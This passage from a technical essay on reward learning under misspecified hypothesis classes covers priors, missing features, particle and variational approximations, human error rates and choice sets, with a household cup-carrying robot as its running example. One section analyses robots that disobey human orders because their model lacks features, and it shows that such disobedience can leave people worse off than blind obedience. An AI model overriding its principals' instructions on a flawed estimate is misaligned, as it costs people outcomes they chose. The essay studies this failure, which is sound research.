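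Chan and colleagues call the fourth assumption standard and note that a uniform prior satisfies it. This is true only if the parameter space includes the true parameters. The cup robot's space lacks the fourth weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to the robot, even if its prior is uniform over the other three weights.

In the simulations, the regions that were supposed to contain the true parameters did so about as often as they should, and they shrank as decisions accumulated. The shrinking is not evidence that a region contains the true parameters, because a learner's uncertainty also shrinks when it converges on the wrong hypothesis.

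### Never, and not in time

If the true hypothesis instead has a little prior probability, its odds relative to hypothesis one might start at one to a million. Each choice of A multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.6, and each choice of B halves them. On average, the log odds rise by 0.0915 nats per choice, which is exactly the divergence of hypothesis one. They must rise by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, for the two hypotheses to be equally probable, which takes about 151 choices. Chance typically shifts that number by fifty or so in either direction.

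| Prior odds of the truth against hypothesis one | Choices to reach even odds | At two choices a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 25 | 3 months |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 151 | 1.5 years |
| 1 to 10<sup>30</sup> | 755 | 7 years |
| 1 to 2<sup>1000</sup> | about 7,600 | 73 years |
| 0 | never | never |

A modest difference in length is enough to put the truth in the row for 2<sup>1000</sup>. Under a simplicity prior, it starts there if it takes about 125 more characters of text to write down than hypothesis one, and each extra bit requires about 7.6 more choices.

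The last two rows are practically the same for a household, since nobody corrects a robot for 73 years, but they need different remedies. If the prior is vanishingly small, more feedback helps, and so do better questions. A comparison provides more than 0.0915 nats if the truth and hypothesis one disagree more sharply on it. A company can validly pool the choices of a thousand households if they share the same values, which would yield 7,600 comparisons in about four weeks. If the prior is exactly zero, neither more feedback nor better questions will help, and someone has to change the hypothesis class or the prior.

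It's hard to tell by watching a learner whether it gave the truth a tiny prior or a prior of zero. If the choices arrive in exact proportion and the truth starts at odds of one to a million, its probability is still below 1 percent after 100 choices, and the system behaves just as it would if the prior were zero. After 200 choices, the odds are about 89 to 1 in favour of the truth.

The wait also depends on how good the best wrong hypothesis is. If hypothesis one predicted 75 percent instead of 60, its divergence would be only 0.007 nats, and a true hypothesis with starting odds of one to a million would need nearly 2,000 choices to reach even odds. Such a small error would rarely matter for the choice between A and B, but it could matter a great deal if the same hypothesis also determined what the system did elsewhere.

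Statisticians have a similar worry about small samples. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) observes that psychologists often choose priors for convenience and rely on the data to outweigh them. This works in large samples under suitable conditions, but some of the groups psychologists study are too small, and a prior that doesn't match reality can then mislead. A robot taught by one person also has only a small sample to learn from.

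### A missing value distorts the others

When the system estimates several quantities from the same feedback, a mistake about one that feedback can't correct pushes its estimates of the others away from their true values, even if its prior ruled out nothing about them.

Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, work this out for a school or an employer that judges people by results. A result depends on ability, the effect of effort, and noise. The judges are certain of a wrong figure for average ability, but their prior on how productive effort is includes the true value. Suppose a student's average score is 70, with 50 points from ability and 20 from effort, and the judges are certain that ability contributes only 40. They conclude that effort contributes 30. This fits the average score perfectly, so more scores will not correct the error.

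The cup robot makes the same kind of mistake. Suppose the person values distance from their body at 2 per metre and doesn't care about the laptop. They push the arm half a metre further from their chest, and each push happens to move the cup 10 centimetres further from the laptop. The push is worth 1 to the person, so with β at 2 they make it 88 percent of the time. The robot can't represent the body, but it can predict the same 88 percent by giving distance from the laptop a weight of 10 per metre. The divergence is then zero, even though the true weight on the laptop is also zero. When the person is out of the room, the robot will make long detours around the laptop for no reason.

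Adding other evidence does not fully correct this error. Suppose half the robot's data are pushes like these, and the other half are choices between paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop, by 50 centimetres. The person is indifferent to that difference, so they pick each path half the time. The weight with the least divergence over the whole mixture is about 0.3 per metre. With that weight, the robot expects the person to push the cup away from their chest 51 percent of the time, but they actually do it 88 percent of the time. The robot still gives the laptop some importance, and it will grow more certain of that weight as more data come in.

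The answer moved from 10 to 0.3 because the mix of situations changed, even though the person's values stayed the same. When the true hypothesis is in the class and the data can distinguish it from the others, the mix affects how fast the learner finds it, but when the true hypothesis is missing, the mix also determines which answer the learner settles on.

### When the learner's actions select its data

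A robot partly determines that mix, because it sees reactions only to its own actions. Esponda and Pouzo defined an equilibrium for such learners. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a learner acts optimally given its beliefs, and it assigns probability only to the hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the truth on the data its actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if such learners' behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

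Actions the learner never takes have no weight in that divergence, so its beliefs about them can stay wrong indefinitely, within the limits of the hypothesis class.

Suppose the cup robot can approach the desk from the left or from the right. The person accepts the cup without complaint on 50 percent of approaches from the left and 70 percent from the right. The robot has two hypotheses, neither of them true. The first predicts 55 percent on the left and 30 on the right, and the second predicts 20 on the left and 65 on the right. If the robot favours the first hypothesis, it goes left. Twenty trips with ten acceptances multiply the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by about 78, so it keeps going left. It never tries the right, where the person's responses would count against the first hypothesis, so the person always gets the worse approach.

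Adding the true hypothesis is not always enough for the robot to learn the truth. Suppose the true hypothesis gives 50 percent on the left and 70 percent on the right, while a rival gives 50 and 30. Trips from the left can't tell the two apart, because both assign them the same probability. If the robot starts out favouring the rival and always takes the approach that looks best, it keeps approaching from the left and never learns which hypothesis is true, even though the true one had a positive prior. This breaks the first assumption of Chan and colleagues, that the situations vary enough to tell the hypotheses apart. To learn the truth, the robot would have to try the right-hand side now and then.

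Trying every option doesn't make up for a missing hypothesis either. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. On average he sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. He believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the line that fits both figures is steeper than any he considers possible. If he charges only 2, his best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would earn 100, so he wants to switch. If he charges only 10, every line that fits implies that the low price would earn more, so he wants to switch back. In the only equilibrium, he charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and he continues to believe that the two prices earn the same even though he keeps seeing sales at both.

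Thompson sampling is a common way to keep a learner exploring. The learner draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out what happens in the long run when there are two actions and two hypotheses that recommend different actions and may both be wrong.

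The outcome depends on which hypothesis each action's data favour. In the robot's case, trips to the left favour the hypothesis under which left is the better choice, and trips to the right favour the one under which right is better. With Thompson sampling, the robot then becomes certain of one of the two, and which one depends on early luck. The robot explores less as the posterior narrows. At odds of 78 to 1, it tries the other side about once in 79 trips, and later it hardly does so at all. If one hypothesis predicts better whichever action the learner takes, the learner becomes certain of that hypothesis from any prior probability above zero.

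Each action can also produce evidence against the hypothesis that recommends it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a firm that underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price. At high prices, it sells less than either of its hypotheses predicts, which favours the hypothesis that recommends a low price. At low prices, it sells more than either predicts, which favours the hypothesis that recommends a high price. When true demand lies in an intermediate range, the firm keeps switching between the two prices, however much data it collects.

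This endless switching is an exception to the general pattern of growing certainty, and it is probably uncommon in large systems. Dai and colleagues found that when the hypotheses are wrong in roughly symmetrical ways, the conditions for a learner to keep switching among all of them become harder to meet as the number of hypotheses grows. They expect a learner with many wrong hypotheses to settle on one or keep switching among a few.

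## Choosing the features and the form of the reward function

Before setting a prior, a designer usually chooses the features the learner will measure and a formula for combining them. The usual formula is a weighted sum, with the prior spread over the weights. If the features or the formula exclude something a person values, no prior over the weights can include it.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

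The cup robot could not take the person's body into account, and a weighted sum of features has the same kind of limitation however many features it includes. Two outcomes with the same feature values get the same total whatever the weights are, so no prior on the weights, whether Gaussian, uniform or based on simplicity, gives any probability to a reward function that assigns them different rewards.

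A weighted sum also restricts the rewards of outcomes with different feature values. Suppose the cup robot can carry a cup 10, 20 or 30 centimetres above the table, with everything else equal. The reward for 20 centimetres is exactly halfway between the other two, so 20 centimetres can never be the single best height. Some people would prefer 20 centimetres, because a lower cup might catch on a book and a higher one would fall further. The robot cannot represent that preference, even though it measures height accurately.

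The restriction tightens as the number of outcomes grows. Scoring ten outcomes takes ten numbers, and a person's values could in principle be any ten. A robot with three weights can represent only a three-dimensional slice of that ten-dimensional space, which excludes almost every way of scoring the outcomes.

Even research on wrong models can assume that the learner's class of reward functions includes the true one. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) makes this assumption, although it studies learners that cannot reproduce an expert's behaviour exactly.

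### Interactions, histories and reversed signs

If a reward function simply adds up the contributions of its features, the effect of one feature cannot depend on another. Suppose a person minds a cup passing close to the laptop when the cup is full but not when it is empty. The robot measures both fullness and closeness, but its formula applies the same penalty for closeness in both cases. Suppose also that the true penalty is 2 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one, that β is 1, and that half the choices involve a full cup and half an empty one. The person then chooses a detour around the laptop 88 percent of the time with a full cup and 50 percent with an empty one, or 69 percent overall. The single penalty that best fits these choices is about 0.8, which is too low for full cups and too high for empty ones. More feedback only increases the robot's confidence in this estimate.

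A designer can fix this by adding "full and close" as a separate feature. But ten features form 45 pairs, so covering every pairwise interaction raises the number of weights from 10 to 55. If the features are all yes-or-no and any group of them may interact, there are 1,023 weights.

Many learners also score each moment separately and add up the scores, so two paths that pass through the same states in a different order get the same total. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. If a person wants the robot to say "hot coffee" before it reaches across them, a reward of this kind can't express that unless the state records whether the robot has already spoken.

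Adding up distances along a path can also hide a single bad moment. The simulated paths in that study have 21 points. One path might stay 30 centimetres from the laptop at every point, for a total of 630, while another stays 33 centimetres away at 20 points and hits it at the remaining one, for a total of 660. If distance is the only feature involving the laptop, any positive weight on it favours the collision. A negative weight favours the safer path, but only by treating closeness to the laptop as good. To represent a person who mainly wants to avoid hitting the laptop, the reward function needs a different feature, such as the path's smallest distance from the laptop.

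A neural network solves only part of the problem. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) replaced the weighted sum with a network that takes 19 numbers describing the scene as input. The network can represent interactions among those numbers, but it still scores one state at a time and adds the scores, so the order of events doesn't affect the total.

Fixing the sign of a weight in advance excludes everyone whose preference has the opposite sign. Hwang and colleagues simulated people with five possible concerns, including how far a mug stays from a laptop and how it is tilted. Each concern's weight could be positive, negative or zero, and at least one had to be nonzero, which gives 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 sets of preferences. If a designer had fixed all five signs, each weight could only be zero or have its fixed sign, leaving 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 31 sets.

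Someone who can't reach far may want a robot to keep a mug close to them, even though keeping it away may seem like a safe preference to assume. If the robot allows only weights of zero or more on distance, and this person's true weight is negative, the best-fitting allowed weight is zero. With enough feedback, the robot becomes nearly certain that the person is indifferent to the mug's distance, when in fact they care about it a great deal.

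### A robot that disobeys because it lacks a feature

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is an early analysis of how a missing feature changes a robot's behaviour. In its set-up, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They share a reward function, a weighted sum of features, but only the person knows the weights. The person follows the noisy-choice model, so each order is evidence about the weights but may be a mistake. In most of the analysis, each step offers a new set of actions that doesn't depend on earlier steps, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

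Milli and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the reward function's weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores highest under that estimate. They measured the second robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows the current order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the average extra reward it earns compared with following that order. If the second robot has a correct model and uses the posterior mean of the weights, its expected advantage is never negative. In the long run, it disobeys only when the order is a mistake. The proof of this long-run result assumes that the prior gives some probability to the true weights.

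A wrong model removes that guarantee. Milli and colleagues prove a lemma that a robot acting on its estimate never follows an order unless some weights available to it make the ordered action optimal. Their example has two features and three actions:

| Action | Features | Reward with weights w₁ and w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | [−1, −1] | −(w₁ + w₂) |
| a₂ | [0, 0] | 0 |
| a₃ | [1, 1] | w₁ + w₂ |

If the sum of the weights is positive, a₃ is best, and if it is negative, a₁ is best. If it is zero, all three actions tie. Action a₂ can never be the single best action, for the same reason that the middle height can't be the single best height for the cup robot.

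Repeating the order doesn't help. Under the noisy-choice model, a₂ is most probable when the weights cancel, and even then its probability is only one third. A hundred orders for a₂ therefore push the robot towards believing that the three actions are equally good. If its estimate favours a₁ or a₃ even slightly, it takes that action instead. Adding a third feature that equals 1 for a₁ and a₃ and 0 for a₂ would fix this, because a negative weight on it can make a₂ the best action.

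Milli and colleagues then ran a simulation with 10 actions and 10 features, drawing the person's weights and every action's features from a standard normal distribution. They set β to 0.5, which they write as 2 because their parameter is the reciprocal of β. The robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the observed orders most probable.

A robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it would have with the correct model. Its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. It eventually gained the largest possible advantage because it could still represent the true weights, with zeros on the extra features.

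The lemma helps explain the difference. With ten actions and one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so the robot will never follow an order for any of the other eight. With two features drawn as in the simulation, on average between five and six of the ten actions can be best, and with nine or more features, all ten can. Each missing feature therefore tends to reduce the number of orders the robot could follow.

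In a rough calculation with the same settings, a robot that follows every order earns about 3.3 per round. After learning all it can, a robot with all ten features earns about 4.7, one with seven earns about 3.9, and one with three earns about 2.5. The break-even point is around five features, so a robot can be missing a few and still do better than by always obeying. But this calculation assumes that all ten features tend to matter equally. If one matters far more than the rest, losing that one may be enough to make obedience the better policy.

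### Checking the early orders

Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect that it lacks features. A maximum-likelihood robot that has seen only one order will follow it whenever some available weights make that order optimal, provided the designer sets the cap on the size of the weights high enough. So if the robot's model is right and such weights nearly always exist, it should follow almost every first order.

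In the test, the robot obeyed its first ten orders. For each one, it also worked out whether it would have obeyed had it seen no other orders. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it started acting on its estimate. Otherwise, it stayed obedient. This robot earned more reward than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as much when none were.

The check works only if some orders are impossible to justify, which requires many actions relative to the number of features. The cup robot usually offers two paths. If the paths differ in any measured feature, some weights favour whichever one the person orders, so the robot always passes, even though it can't represent the person's body. Even in the ten-action simulation, a robot with nine features would pass. Later tests, such as those Bobu and colleagues built for robot arms, instead measure how well the available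 hypotheses explain what a person does.

### What surplus features cost

Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of including extra features. The conditions in their simulation favoured this rule, because the extra features were random numbers unrelated to the real ones and the robot kept receiving orders, whereas a household robot gets little feedback and its features overlap.

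When a learner fits d weights to n choices by maximum likelihood, errors in the weights raise its log loss by about d/(2n) nats per future choice, once n is large. That increase shrinks as choices accumulate, while the loss from a missing feature stays the same. Suppose leaving out a feature adds 0.01 nats per choice, and a designer adds 20 candidate features in the hope of including it. The extra weights add more loss than the omission did until the robot has seen about 1,000 choices. At two choices a week, that takes nearly ten years, unless households with the same values pool their choices.

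Hwang and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in experiments. When they trained their network without specifying which of the 19 numbers mattered for an instruction, it needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

Surplus features also pick up spurious weights. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a robot arm carrying coffee past objects that mattered to the person, such as a laptop, and four that did not: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The demonstrations left weights on the irrelevant objects. Pulling those weights towards zero before asking the person to compare paths improved the robot's choices, as measured by the person's true reward function. Their full method also discarded what the demonstrations suggested about features the person had neglected while teaching. Across 20 conditions in two scenes, the full method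 beat the standard one by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten.

A spurious weight can also hide the fact that a feature is missing. When the cup robot put a large weight on the laptop to explain pushes away from the person's body, its predictions were perfect. Without the laptop feature, it would have predicted such a push half the time, while the actual rate was 88 percent. That mismatch could have alerted the designer to the missing feature.

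Some evidence suggests that moderate mistakes in the feature list do little harm. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, simulated a building with eight heating zones. One program, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow. Another, the follower, runs the heating according to its own reward function, which the leader has to infer. The leader's return was about −130 with the right features, and between −128 and −129 when the follower's reward contained interactions that the leader could not represent. It was about −132 with two useless features added and about −131 with five. When the leader ignored the follower's reactions, its return was −153.

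But these figures measure how well the leader achieved its own goals, not how well it understood the follower's. In another run, Kusaka and colleagues fixed three of the follower's estimated weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, and the leader's return was still about −130. The leader could do well while being badly wrong about what the follower valued. The same mistake could matter far more for a household robot, which is supposed to serve the person whose values it is learning.

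On balance, the rule is still good advice for features that a designer has some reason to suspect matter. With more data, the robot can eventually learn that a feature is irrelevant, provided it varies separately from the others, but no amount of data lets it add a feature the designer left out. The rule is much weaker as advice to include everything the robot can measure, at least when only one person is teaching it.

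### Features proposed by language models

Language models can now suggest features easily and pick out the ones that seem relevant. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from a task, identify which of these objectives the system can measure from its observations, and write each measurable objective as a short program. The reward is a weighted sum of the programs' outputs.

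This procedure could easily turn up a concern that an engineer forgot. For example, a language model may well mention that nobody wants hot coffee near their chest. But if the robot's observations don't include the person's position, the procedure can't turn that concern into a feature. Because the stakeholder is simulated, it may also miss something that only this particular user cares about. Designers who use the procedure should keep the list of objectives it rejected as unmeasurable, because each is a known gap in the hypothesis class.

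Filtering features can also exclude values. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, a robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, since the person may have neglected them, and asks for new demonstrations that attend to them. Before this step, GPT-5.2 judges whether a typical human would consider each feature necessary. The prompt tells it to answer no when the relevance is unclear. If the answer is no, the robot doesn't check whether the person neglected that feature or ask about it. Someone with an apple allergy might want their cup kept away from the apple, but the robot would never ask for demonstrations of this. The experiments could not reveal this failure, because the simulated people gave the apple and the other distracting objects a weight of exactly zero.

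A designer can reduce the damage by discouraging a feature instead of deleting it. Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which of the 19 numbers mattered for each instruction and compared two ways of using its answers. One set the numbers it marked irrelevant to zero. The other kept them but penalised the network when changing them changed its reward. Deletion performed poorly with GPT-4o's markings, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still improved on using no markings. Hwang and colleagues think deletion probably failed because it stopped the network from learning from numbers that GPT-4o had wrongly marked irrelevant.

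Such mistakes were fairly common when the instructions were vague. GPT-4o found all the relevant numbers when the instruction was clear but only 91 percent of them when it was something like "Stay away". After GPT-5 rewrote the vague instructions to be specific, GPT-4o marked fewer irrelevant numbers as relevant, but it found only 88 percent of the relevant ones.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues also avoid deletion. They give each feature that a language model considers irrelevant a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, which is narrower the more likely the feature is to be irrelevant. This leaves every weight open in principle, but a narrow prior can take a long time to overcome. If the prior on the laptop weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the true weight is 2, the prior density at 2 is e<sup>−50</sup> times the density at 0, or about one part in 10<sup>22</sup>.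 With the 50-centimetre detours from earlier, each worth about 0.33 nats on average, a weight of 2 needs about 150 choices to become as probable as a weight of 0. The estimate starts to rise sooner, because the weights in between are less improbable. The user study gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so it didn't test how people fare when the language model gets the sorting wrong.

Other systems use a language model only to adjust the weights. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), the model proposes weights and revises them over five rounds based on how an agent trained with them performs. The feature programs stay fixed, so the model can't add a missing feature even if the agent performs poorly.

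*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds an unknown factor to each recorded trajectory to represent whatever the data omit. It uses the size of that factor to estimate how much missing information would be needed to explain the behaviour. A large factor suggests that the recorded features are not enough, but it doesn't identify what is missing. Someone still has to work out that the person was protecting their chest, and then give the robot a way to measure the distance.

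## Setting the range of the prior, the approximation and the human error rate

Even when the features and the formula can express what a person values, three numerical settings can rule it out: the range of weights the prior covers, the way the program stores its beliefs, and the assumed rate of human error. Designers often choose all three for convenience.

### How far the prior reaches

Suppose the cup robot is learning only its laptop weight, from choices between paths that pass 10 and 60 centimetres from the laptop, with β fixed at 2. The designer expects small weights and uses a uniform prior from −1 to 1 per metre. The person's true weight is 3, so they take the detour 95 percent of the time. With a weight of 1, the largest the prior allows, they would take it 73 percent of the time.

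After 95 detours in 100 choices, about 91 percent of the posterior lies between 0.9 and 1. Its mean is about 0.96 and its standard deviation about 0.04, so the estimate looks precise. More choices push the posterior closer to 1, as Berk's theorem implies. The robot has learned that the person wants the cup away from the laptop, but it underestimates how much delay they would accept to keep it away.

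A posterior concentrated at an edge of the range is at least easy to see on a plot. A range from −10 to 10 would also have had little downside. It would have cut the prior density at each of the old weights to a tenth, which a few informative choices would offset.

A standard normal prior doesn't rule out any weight, but its tails are thin. If the true weight is 8, the prior density there is e<sup>−32</sup> times the density at the peak, or about one part in 80 trillion. Someone with that weight takes the detour practically every time. After 230 detours, the robot's most probable weight is still only about 4, and reaching 6 takes about 2,800 detours. Learning is slow partly because this choice barely distinguishes between large weights, since 4 and 8 both predict the detour at least 98 percent of the time.

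The robot learns much faster from a harder question. Suppose it already knows how much this person dislikes delay, and it offers a detour whose delay counts as a loss of 3 to them. With a weight of 8, the detour is still better by 1, so they take it 88 percent of the time, while someone with a weight of 6 would be indifferent. If the person takes 14 of 16 such detours, the most probable weight is already 6.

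The designer can also give the prior heavier tails. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 has 73 percent of its peak density at 8. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution, has about one 500th of its peak density there. The Cauchy distribution has even heavier tails, with one 65th of its peak density at 8, but it has no mean. A robot that starts with a Cauchy prior therefore can't calculate the expected benefit of a detour before it has data. This is a small version of the problem de Blanc found with unbounded utilities.

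### When a bound on the weights excludes nothing

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues require the weight vector to have a length of at most 1, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If β can take any positive value, this bound excludes no direction, meaning no set of trade-offs between the features, because the noisy-choice model uses only the product of β and the weights. For example, weights of 3 and −4 form a vector of length 5, which exceeds the bound. With β at 2, their products are 6 and −8. Weights of 0.6 and −0.8, whose vector has length 1, give the same products with β at 10, so both versions predict the same choices and rank all options the same way.

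The bound does exclude some value hypotheses once the scale is fixed, for example by holding β at 2 or by setting one weight to a known number. Because the total length of the weight vector is limited, a large weight then also leaves less room for the others. Merker and colleagues saw this when they simulated people who answered questions by attending only to the features that earlier teaching had neglected. As the robot learned that those features had large weights, its estimates of the other weights had to shrink. Partly for this reason, the robot did worse in the long run with such answers than with ordinary ones when it used the standard prior.

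A prior can also include every direction but give some kinds of direction very little probability. With ten features and a uniform prior over directions, there is only about a 1 in 600 chance that one of the weights makes up more than 90 percent of the vector's length. Someone who cares about almost nothing except keeping hot coffee away from a child is therefore improbable under this prior, even if the designer never intended that.

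### What the program stores

A posterior over many weights rarely has a simple formula, so programs store an approximation, which can assign zero probability where the designer's prior did not. A grid, for instance, keeps only certain values of each weight. Narrow gaps between the values matter little, because a slightly wrong reward function does the person little harm, but the grid, like a uniform prior, gives zero probability to weights beyond its ends. Grids also grow quickly with the number of weights. With ten values for each weight, three weights make 1,000 combinations and ten weights make 10 billion.

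A common alternative is to draw, say, 1,000 sets of weights from the prior and track only those. Each draw, or particle, gains or loses probability as feedback arrives. Suppose the person's values lie in a region with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. All 1,000 draws miss that region with probability 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90 percent. If they do, the program gives the region a probability of exactly zero, even though the prior did not, and reweighting the existing particles cannot raise it. The program needs about 30,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of at least one particle in the region.

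Regions this small are common. With three weights and a uniform prior from −1 to 1 on each, the region in which every weight is within 0.1 of the truth usually has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. With ten weights, the probability is usually 1 in 10 billion.

Many programs also resample, copying the probable particles and deleting the improbable ones. Resampling alone makes exclusion worse, because a deleted set of weights can't return even if later feedback would have favoured it. To fix this, the program can move the particles after resampling. It proposes a small random change to a particle's weights, then compares the prior times the likelihood of all the feedback so far at the new and old weights. If the new product is higher, the program accepts the change. If it is lower, the program accepts the change with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. Repeated moves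 can carry particles into regions that the first draw missed.

Moves never enter a region where the prior is zero, however, and small steps can fail to cross an improbable gap. If the weights in the gap are e<sup>20</sup> times less probable than a particle's current weights, the program accepts a step into the gap about once in 500 million attempts. Checking a move also takes a lot of computation when people teach by demonstrations with many steps, since the robot may have to work out the best plan for each new set of weights. Bajgar and colleagues give this as one reason why early sampling methods worked only on small problems. When there are few weights and the feedback is simple, the program can draw fresh samples instead, as Merker and colleagues did after every answer in their user study.

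A point estimate keeps only one set of weights. If the program refits it to all the feedback each time, new choices can move the estimate anywhere in the class, so it doesn't permanently rule out any set in that class. But whenever the robot acts, it treats every other set as impossible. According to Bajgar and colleagues, the learners that have reached real-world scale, including those for Google Maps navigation and driving, generally work this way.

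An ensemble trains several estimates and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Even if five members were perfect draws from the posterior, they would all miss a region with 10 percent posterior probability about 59 percent of the time.

Variational methods pick the closest member of a convenient family of distributions, often the Gaussians. Suppose half of a robot's users want a mug close to them, with weights around −2, and half want it kept away, with weights around 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.3. The usual fitting rule heavily penalises a Gaussian for covering improbable weights, so the best fit covers one group and misses the other. The fitted density at the centre of the missed group is then e<sup>−89</sup> times its peak. Matching the overall mean and spread instead gives a broad Gaussian centred on zero, where there are hardly any users. Merker and colleagues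 fitted a Gaussian to posterior samples this second way, and their simulated robot did worse with it than with the original posterior.

Bajgar and colleagues measured how much uncertainty a variational approximation can lose. They generated 100 small grid worlds with Gaussian rewards and simulated demonstrators who followed the noisy-choice model, so any error came from the approximation or from limited data. An earlier variational method, AVRIL, produced 90 percent intervals that contained the true reward in only 52 percent of states. AVRIL ties its distribution over rewards to a single estimate of each action's value, which removes much of the real uncertainty. Their own method, which also keeps uncertainty about the actions' values, reached 90 percent, and a slow sampling method they used as a reference reached 89 percent.

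AVRIL's overconfidence also affected its later learning. When each method could select where to request the next demonstration, AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

A method can have good 90 percent intervals and still be inaccurate in the tails, though, which is where a person with unusual values falls. Bajgar and colleagues also used each method to plan for the worst tenth of the reward functions it treated as possible. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and perfect behaviour 100, their method averaged about 50 in those worst cases and the reference method about 62. They suggest that their approximation is less accurate in the tails than in the middle.

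### Assuming that people never slip

A likelihood of zero excludes a hypothesis, just as a prior of zero does. If a system assumes that people always answer correctly, but a person errs on 5 percent of answers and each error contradicts the true hypothesis, then that hypothesis has a probability of 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 0.36, of remaining after 20 answers and 0.006 after 100. Once it is excluded, its probability is divided among the remaining hypotheses, including any that remain only because the questions never tested them.

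An error rate of 5 percent is probably too low for difficult judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement rates of 63 to 77 percent among annotators, or between annotators and researchers. If two people had the same values and erred independently, 77 percent agreement would imply an error rate of about 13 percent each, and 63 percent agreement would imply about 25 percent. Some of the disagreement surely reflects different values, so these error rates are closer to upper limits. At 13 percent, the true hypothesis would survive 20 answers about 6 percent of the time.

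The noisy-choice model avoids probabilities of exactly zero, but a high β can bring them very close. If β is 10 and one option is better by 5, the model gives the worse option a probability of about e<sup>−50</sup>. If the person then presses the wrong button once, it takes 72 correct choices to restore the odds of the true hypothesis against the hypothesis that the person is indifferent.

The repair is a floor under the likelihood. The designer assumes that on some fraction of answers, say 2 percent, the person picks at random:

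P(answer) = 0.98 × probability under the noisy-choice model + 0.02 × ½

Every answer now has a probability between 1 and 99 percent, and six correct choices undo the effect of the mistake. The 99 percent ceiling also limits how much the robot can learn from one answer.

| Floor | Most that one answer can multiply the odds | Consistent answers to overturn odds of a million to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1 |
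| 1% | 99 | 4 |
| 5% | 19 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 7 |
| 25% | 3 | 13 |

These are best cases, in which the hypotheses disagree completely about every answer. Here, a floor of a few percent requires only a few extra answers and protects against a permanent mistake, so there seems to be no good reason to leave it out. Raising the floor far above the real error rate wastes feedback, which matters when one household supplies all of it.

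At the other extreme, the robot learns nothing about a feature's weight. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which measures how carefully the person attended to that feature. When a feature's β is close to zero, every value of its weight gives the demonstrations the same likelihood, so the prior on that weight does not change.

*Asking Smarter Questions* uses such zeros on purpose. The robot asks the person to concentrate on one feature, such as distance from their body, and then sets β to zero for all the others. If the person ignores the request and rejects a path because it passes too close to the laptop, the robot can only attribute the rejection to their preference about distance from their body. This could easily happen, since one of the 12 participants in the user study told the researchers that they liked balancing the features themselves.

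### Options the person never had

The noisy-choice formula divides by a sum over all the options, so the robot also needs to know what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about the options. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

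Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through grid worlds that contained lava and a goal. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which were on the robot's list of options. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot given the correct list. The robot's prior always included the true weights, so all the regret came from the wrong list of options.

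The median regret was zero for every kind of error they tested, because the robot often chose the same plan anyway. When the person could take the best route and the robot knew they could, average regret was also within 0.04 of zero. Robots that overlooked some of the person's options tended to become overconfident, and robots that imagined extra ones tended to become underconfident. Freedman and colleagues proved that these errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same route from their real options as from the ones the robot assumes, and if each mistake is as likely as its reverse, though real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly balanced.

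When the robot wrongly thought the best route was available to the person and also overlooked some of the routes the person had, the average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. The person's choice can then be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learns the opposite of the truth. When the list included everything the person could do, as well as things they couldn't, the average regret was 0.23. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of a long list.

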